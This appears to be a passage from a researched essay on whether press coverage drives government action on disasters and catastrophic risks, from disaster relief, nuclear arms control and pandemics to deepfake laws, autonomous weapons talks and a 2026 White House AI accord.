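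Eisensee and Strömberg then measured how much other news there was. One measure was whether the Olympic Games took place in the days after the disaster. The other, which they call news pressure, was the time a typical broadcast spent on its top three items, averaged over the following 40 days. On the day a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson, those items took up sixteen and a half minutes. Neither measure should be related to how many people an earthquake kills abroad, and they confirmed that disasters were no less severe when other news was plentiful.

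Finally, they compared disasters, controlling for type, country, month and year. When the top three items took up an extra 2.4 minutes, the chance of coverage fell by 4 percentage points and the chance of relief by 3. During the Olympics, the chance of coverage fell by about 5 points and the chance of relief by about 6.

The effect of coverage on relief can be estimated by dividing the change in relief by the change in coverage. Suppose 1,000 disasters happen when news pressure is 2.4 minutes higher. About 40 of them lose coverage and 30 lose relief. If other news can affect relief only by displacing coverage, then 30 of the 40 disasters that lost coverage, or 75%, lost relief as a result. The full calculation, which uses both measures and more controls, gives an effect of 68 percentage points. Its standard error is 25 points, so the true effect could easily be 40 points or 90.

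That estimate applies only to borderline disasters, which get onto television only when there is little other news. A catastrophe like the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami would have received aid anyway, and many small floods would never have received any. Across all disasters, the average effect of coverage is probably no more than 16 points. Even so, a disaster at the busiest time for news needed about six times as many deaths as one at the quietest time to have the same chance of relief. During the Olympics it needed about three times as many.

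The method fails if busy news distracts the officials who decide on relief. An ambassador who is following a war may have no time for a flood, regardless of what television covers. To check for this, Eisensee and Strömberg dropped the four summer Games that caused political disputes, and the link between the Olympics and relief was just as strong. They also dropped the third of each year with the most news pressure. The estimated effect of coverage hardly changed, though it became far less precise because there was much less data. The Olympics seem unlikely to keep diplomats from acting on a disaster, but distraction may still explain a little of the result.

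The networks also favoured some kinds of disaster, covering around 30% of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions but less than 5% of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. For every person killed by a volcano, nearly 39,000 had to die in a food shortage to get the same expected coverage. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar pattern in 135 million articles published since 2016. Earthquakes, accidents and wildfires got more foreign coverage than floods, droughts and extreme temperatures.

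### From relief to prevention

Decisions about disaster relief are unusually easy for the press to influence. The agency already had a budget and a procedure, and for most of the period an ambassador could release up to $25,000 by declaring a disaster. In terms of Kingdon's policy window, the solution was always ready and hardly anyone opposed it, so somebody only had to notice the problem. By contrast, a government that wants to prevent a laboratory accident or restrain an AI company has to write rules, find money and overcome opponents.

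Voters also give politicians more reason to fund disaster relief than preparedness. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American disaster spending with election results and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief but not for preparedness. Yet the paper estimates that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage.

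Coverage can still encourage prevention, at least after a disaster. Magontier (2020), in *Does Media Coverage Affect Governments’ Preparation for Natural Disasters?*, studied American towns hit by storms. A flood wall makes residents safer, but it also shows potential home buyers that the area floods. If the local paper has already reported the flooding, the wall reveals nothing new. Magontier therefore expected local governments to prepare more when newspapers had covered the storm.

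Newspapers write more about a storm when it hits more of their readers. Two neighbouring areas hit by the same storm can therefore get different amounts of coverage, if most readers of one area's newspaper live in the storm's path and most readers of the other's live elsewhere. Within the same county and year, a one-standard-deviation increase in coverage raised the number of protective projects by 54%. Where coverage was low, towns started no projects after a storm. The difference came mainly from visible construction, which fits the idea that governments worry such projects will advertise a risk. That worry has some basis, since house sales fell by almost 2% in areas with more coverage.

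This is the best evidence that the press can affect prevention. But the coverage helped towns prepare for another storm just after they had all been through one, and the federal government paid at least 75% of the cost of each project. Nuclear war and AI takeover have no comparable earlier case, and nobody has tested equally well whether coverage leads governments to prepare for something that has never happened.

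### Questions in parliament

Studies of parliaments cover a wider range of subjects, but their evidence of causation is weaker. Walgrave and Nuytemans (2004), in *Specifying the media's political agenda-setting power*, followed 110 issues in Belgium week by week from 1993 to 2000. They tested whether coverage of an issue predicted how much attention parliament and the cabinet gave it one to four weeks later, after allowing for what politicians were already discussing.

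Coverage predicted political attention, but only slightly. When television coverage of an issue rose by one standard deviation, attention to it in parliament and in the cabinet rose by about 0.03 standard deviations the following week. Newspapers had a similar effect on parliament after four weeks and no detectable effect on the cabinet. Parliament's attention to an issue two weeks earlier predicted its current attention about six times as strongly as television coverage did. Events in foreign countries took up 16% of Flemish television news but only 0.1% of cabinet business.

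These averages may hide large effects on a few issues, since most news in most weeks gives a cabinet no reason to act. Walgrave and Nuytemans also warn that some of their results for shorter periods look like statistical accidents. *When the media matter for politics* (Vliegenthart and Walgrave, 2011), a later study of much the same years, found that the media had considerable influence on parliament and that this influence grew over time. The earlier analysis found no such growth. The wider literature is just as divided. Of the 19 studies reviewed in *Minimal or Massive* (Van Aelst and Walgrave, 2011), eight found considerable media influence on politics and four found some.

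Researchers agree more about which politicians respond. *Do the media set the parliamentary agenda?* (Vliegenthart, Walgrave and colleagues, 2016) analysed 97,634 parliamentary questions in seven European countries. News coverage led to parliamentary questions more often than the reverse, and opposition parties reacted to coverage more than governing parties did. The news often reports failures, which opposition parties can use to attack the government.

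Walgrave's research in Belgium suggests that the press has more influence over symbolic acts, such as questions in parliament, than over laws and budgets. These questions take little effort and usually change nothing. There are similar examples from other countries. Walgrave and Nuytemans cite research showing that President Reagan talked a great deal about education but did very little about it. Kingdon interviewed Washington insiders and concluded that cases of real media influence on the government's agenda were fairly rare. But losing coverage does seem to matter. Snyder and Strömberg found in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* that where local papers wrote less about members of the US House of Representatives, voters knew less about them, and both the politicians' actions and policy changed.

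### The freeze and Nunn–Lugar

The nuclear freeze movement got more press attention than almost any other campaign about a catastrophic risk, and people still argue about what it achieved. The House passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected one that October, and neither superpower stopped building nuclear weapons. But in 1987 Reagan, who had come to office as a critic of arms control, signed a treaty with Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles.

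Historians such as Lawrence Wittner give the movement much of the credit. Reagan proposed talks on long-range missiles in May 1982, two months after senators introduced a freeze resolution and a month before the huge march in New York. Robert McFarlane, one of Reagan's national security advisers, later said that the White House saw the movement as a threat to funding for new weapons and to Reagan's re-election. Congress also limited the number of new MX missiles to 50, half of what Reagan wanted. Democratic legislatures seem to respond to protests that make the news. *The Media as a Dual Mediator of the Political Agenda-Setting Effect* (Vliegenthart, Walgrave and colleagues, 2016) found that coverage of protest increased parliamentary attention in six European countries.

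In other accounts, the American movement had little influence. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and in November 1981, before the freeze became a national cause, he first proposed eliminating the missiles covered by the 1987 treaty. His supporters credit the military build-up that the movement opposed, and many historians give most of the credit to Gorbachev, who took power in 1985 and accepted terms that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. The political scientist Beth Fischer dates the change in Reagan's policy to January 1984, which is too early for Gorbachev to have caused it. She points to the war scares of late 1983 and to The Day After, which Reagan watched before it was broadcast. He wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed.

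The nuclear freeze movement probably brought arms talks forward, softened Reagan's language and reduced the number of missiles the Pentagon got. It is much harder to credit the movement with the 1987 INF Treaty, because by then the crowds and most of the coverage had gone, and the Soviet leadership had changed completely. The film The Day After may have influenced policy more through its effect on Reagan than through its effect on the other 100 million viewers, whose views on nuclear policy barely changed.

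The Nunn–Lugar programme became law in December 1991 with no comparable movement behind it. As the Soviet Union fell apart, thousands of nuclear weapons were spread across what would soon be several countries. That autumn, Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin proposed spending $1 billion of the defence budget on aid to the Soviet Union, but had to withdraw the plan because voters in a recession didn't want to send money to an old enemy. Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar then proposed a narrower plan to spend $400 million on securing and destroying weapons. A Harvard group led by Ashton Carter had just finished a study of the danger, and Carter briefed senators over breakfast. The Senate approved the proposal by 86 votes to 8 within days.

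The programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads, and Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up all the nuclear weapons on their territory. That is a far more definite result than anyone can attribute to the freeze. Congress acted amid heavy press coverage, since the Soviet collapse was the biggest story in the world, but the coverage did not produce public demand for the programme, and public opinion was an obstacle to it. Nunn and Lugar succeeded because they had a ready proposal, expert evidence and colleagues in both parties who trusted them. They also had a willing partner in Moscow, which the freeze movement lacked in 1982.

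### Anthrax, bird flu and COVID-19

The anthrax letters of 2001 led to large changes in American policy. Congress tightened the rules on dangerous pathogens within a year. In July 2004 it passed Project BioShield, which set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs against biological and other unconventional weapons. The vote was 99 to 0 in the Senate and 414 to 2 in the House.

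BioShield passed almost three years after the letters, when they were no longer front-page news. It was meant to guarantee drug companies a buyer for products that would be needed only if there was an attack. The first big contract, worth $877 million, went to a small company called VaxGen for an anthrax vaccine. VaxGen missed its deadlines and lost the contract in 2006 without delivering a dose. But the programme survived and later helped pay for a new smallpox vaccine, which American health officials used against mpox in 2022.

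The disputes over laboratory safety also led to action. In March 2012, during the argument over the H5N1 experiments, the US government introduced a policy for reviewing research that could be misused. In October 2014, three months after the reports of mishandled anthrax and forgotten smallpox, the government stopped funding some experiments that make flu and similar viruses more dangerous. Ebola was dominating the news by then, so officials evidently did not need continuing coverage of laboratories to follow through. The pause lasted until December 2017, when a review process replaced it.

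COVID-19 got far more coverage than any of these events, yet the main international agreement it produced took over five years. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided in December 2021 to negotiate, missed their deadline of May 2024, and adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. The key committee vote was 124 to 0 with 11 abstentions, and the United States, which was leaving the WHO, took no part. Members left one of the hardest questions, how countries should share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them, to an annex, and no country could sign the agreement until they settled it. The agreement will then bind only the countries that ratify it, and only after 60 have done so.

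This comparison is unfair in one respect, because BioShield needed approval from one legislature and the Pandemic Agreement needed it from most of the world. Congress's response to COVID-19 is a better comparison. Congress spent trillions of dollars on the emergency, but when President Biden asked in 2022 for more than $80 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, it did not provide the money. This fits Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters reward spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Neither the number of deaths nor the amount of coverage explains why Congress paid for preparedness in 2004 and refused in 2022. Part of the reason may be that BioShield protected Americans from terrorists, which both parties wanted to be seen doing, while by 2022 the pandemic had become a partisan issue.

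### Deepfakes and autonomous weapons

The Take It Down Act became law in May 2025, 16 months after fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread on X. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. Most states already had laws against sharing real images, so Congress had models to copy. Very few people in Washington wanted to argue against the bill. Teenage victims spoke in public, large technology companies supported it, and the House passed it by 409 to 2.

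Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty. The latest attempt was a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, which was due to consider what could form the basis of an agreement (Travers, 2026, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*). The 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could not agree to start negotiating a binding ban. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) describes the conference's result as a bare minimum, and *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition.

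The conference did keep the talks going. Government experts will continue drafting a text until 2028 and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). More than 100 countries wanted a new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating one within a year. The session ended just before five in the morning, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), summarising a Guardian report.

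The failure came in a year when military AI was in the news more than before, with the strike on a school in Minab and Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. More coverage would probably not have changed the result. The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a treaty that all the others want, and the Russian government has little to fear from critical newspapers. The same convention did ban blinding lasers in 1995, but by then the United States had decided that it could do without them. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate outside the convention, as supporters of the landmine ban did in 1997, but the countries most likely to use the weapons would probably stay away.

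### The White House accord

The surge in press attention in September 2026 has already had some results. On 29 September, three weeks after Jacob Coxon's post, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Its commitments are voluntary. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

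The speed suggests that the surge played a part, since President Trump had said two weeks earlier that he had no concerns about AI. But the companies had their own reasons to sign, including the prospect of stricter laws. The accord also called for measures that were ready. Several of the companies already had safety teams, and seven AI companies had promised President Biden outside testing in July 2023, after the previous wave of warnings. The July 2026 letter had called for tools to slow AI development, but nobody has built them yet, so no government could have adopted them in three weeks.

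The policies introduced in 2023 have only partly lasted. That October, Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it in January 2025, on the first day of his new term. Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023, still tests new models under the name AI Security Institute. Its survival fits Peters and Hogwood's finding that organisations in Washington founded at a peak of concern were more often replaced or reorganised than simply abolished.

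Congress also had proposals ready. Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a ban on superintelligence before Coxon resigned, and in September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing. Neither seems to have become law by early December 2026. Legislators wrote the existing binding rules before the surge in news coverage of AI takeover. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and the European Union's rules for the most capable general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

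The companies will have to meet the accord's December and January deadlines after most of the attention has gone. Outsiders should soon be able to see whether each company has hired an auditor. It will take longer to learn whether the auditors can examine unreleased models, publish what they find and keep their contracts if they criticise the client. If the companies meet the deadlines but the auditors can do none of this, the accord will look like the symbolic politics that Walgrave's research leads us to expect.

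### Who has to agree

The time governments took in these cases has more to do with who had to agree than with how much coverage there was.

| What prompted the decision | Result | Time taken | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Biden calls, January 2024 | Ban on AI voices in robocalls | Under 3 weeks | One federal agency |
| Coxon's warning, September 2026 | Voluntary White House accord | 3 weeks | The White House and the companies |
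| Failed Soviet coup, August 1991 | Nunn–Lugar programme | Under 4 months | Congress and the president |
| Taylor Swift images, January 2024 | Take It Down Act | 16 months | Congress and the president |
| Anthrax letters, autumn 2001 | Project BioShield | Almost 3 years | Congress and the president |
| COVID-19 pandemic, March 2020 | Pandemic Agreement adopted, not yet in force at adoption | 5 years | Two-thirds of WHO members voting |
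| Launch of the killer robots campaign, April 2013 | No treaty by November 2026 | More than 13 years | All 128 countries in the convention |

The agency decided on robocalls quickly because it only had to rule that an existing law covered AI voices. The WHO could adopt its agreement without the United States because it needed only a two-thirds majority, while every country had a veto in the talks on autonomous weapons. Of the three acts of Congress, the one with the least public support passed fastest.

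Seven cases chosen for their interest can't establish a rule, and the starting dates are partly a matter of judgement. One could date the deepfake problem to 2019 or the bioweapons problem to the 1970s. Coverage may also have been necessary but not sufficient in most of these cases. The robocall ruling and the accord probably would not have happened so soon if nobody had reported the events that came before them.

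### The costs of attention

Intense coverage can push governments into bad decisions. On 24 October 2014, the day after New York's first Ebola diagnosis, the governors of New York and New Jersey ordered quarantines for health workers who had treated Ebola patients in West Africa. One of the governors was up for re-election eleven days later. Officials in New Jersey kept a nurse, Kaci Hickox, in a tent outside a hospital for three days, although she had no symptoms and tested negative. People without symptoms do not spread Ebola, and public health experts warned that the policy would discourage volunteers from fighting the epidemic where it was killing thousands.

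Some decisions are only symbolic. On the day of the White House accord, an executive order told federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for all AI but left the legal definition unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). A measure like this lets a government appear to be acting. The Take It Down Act is a much more substantial law, but civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that its 48-hour rule would encourage websites to delete lawful material without checking it. The bill passed by 409 to 2, and few legislators have an incentive to fix that kind of problem in a bill with so much support.

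Attention may also divide people who would otherwise agree. The political scientist Frances Lee found that US senators voted more along party lines on a subject when the president had taken it up, even on subjects such as space policy that have little to do with left and right. She studied presidents rather than the press, but presidents tend to take up what is in the news. BioShield and the deepfake law both passed almost unanimously after heavy coverage, so polarisation is not inevitable. It seems most likely when a rule would require ordinary people to change how they live, as the COVID-19 rules did.

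California's AI bills show how hard it is to separate the effects of publicity from the effects of a bill's content. In 2024 the state legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm. It set off a national argument involving Elon Musk, Nancy Pelosi and most of the leading AI companies, and the governor vetoed it. A later bill by the same senator drew less attention and is now law. The lack of publicity may have helped, but the second bill also required less of developers, and it omitted the first bill's rules on liability for catastrophes.

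Some agreements depend on secrecy. In October 1962 President Kennedy privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey if the Soviet Union took its missiles out of Cuba. Both governments kept the promise secret, and the full story came out only in the late 1980s. If a newspaper had reported the offer that week, the deal might have become impossible, because Kennedy would have seemed to be abandoning an ally under threat.

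A lack of press attention helps only when the people who know about a danger want to reduce it. Nunn and Lugar did, as did Kennedy and Khrushchev by the end of the Cuban crisis. The officials who hid the cause of the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk used the lack of scrutiny to protect a weapons programme that broke an international treaty. American and Russian leaders also faced little press attention in the years before New START expired, but they let it lapse without agreeing on a replacement.
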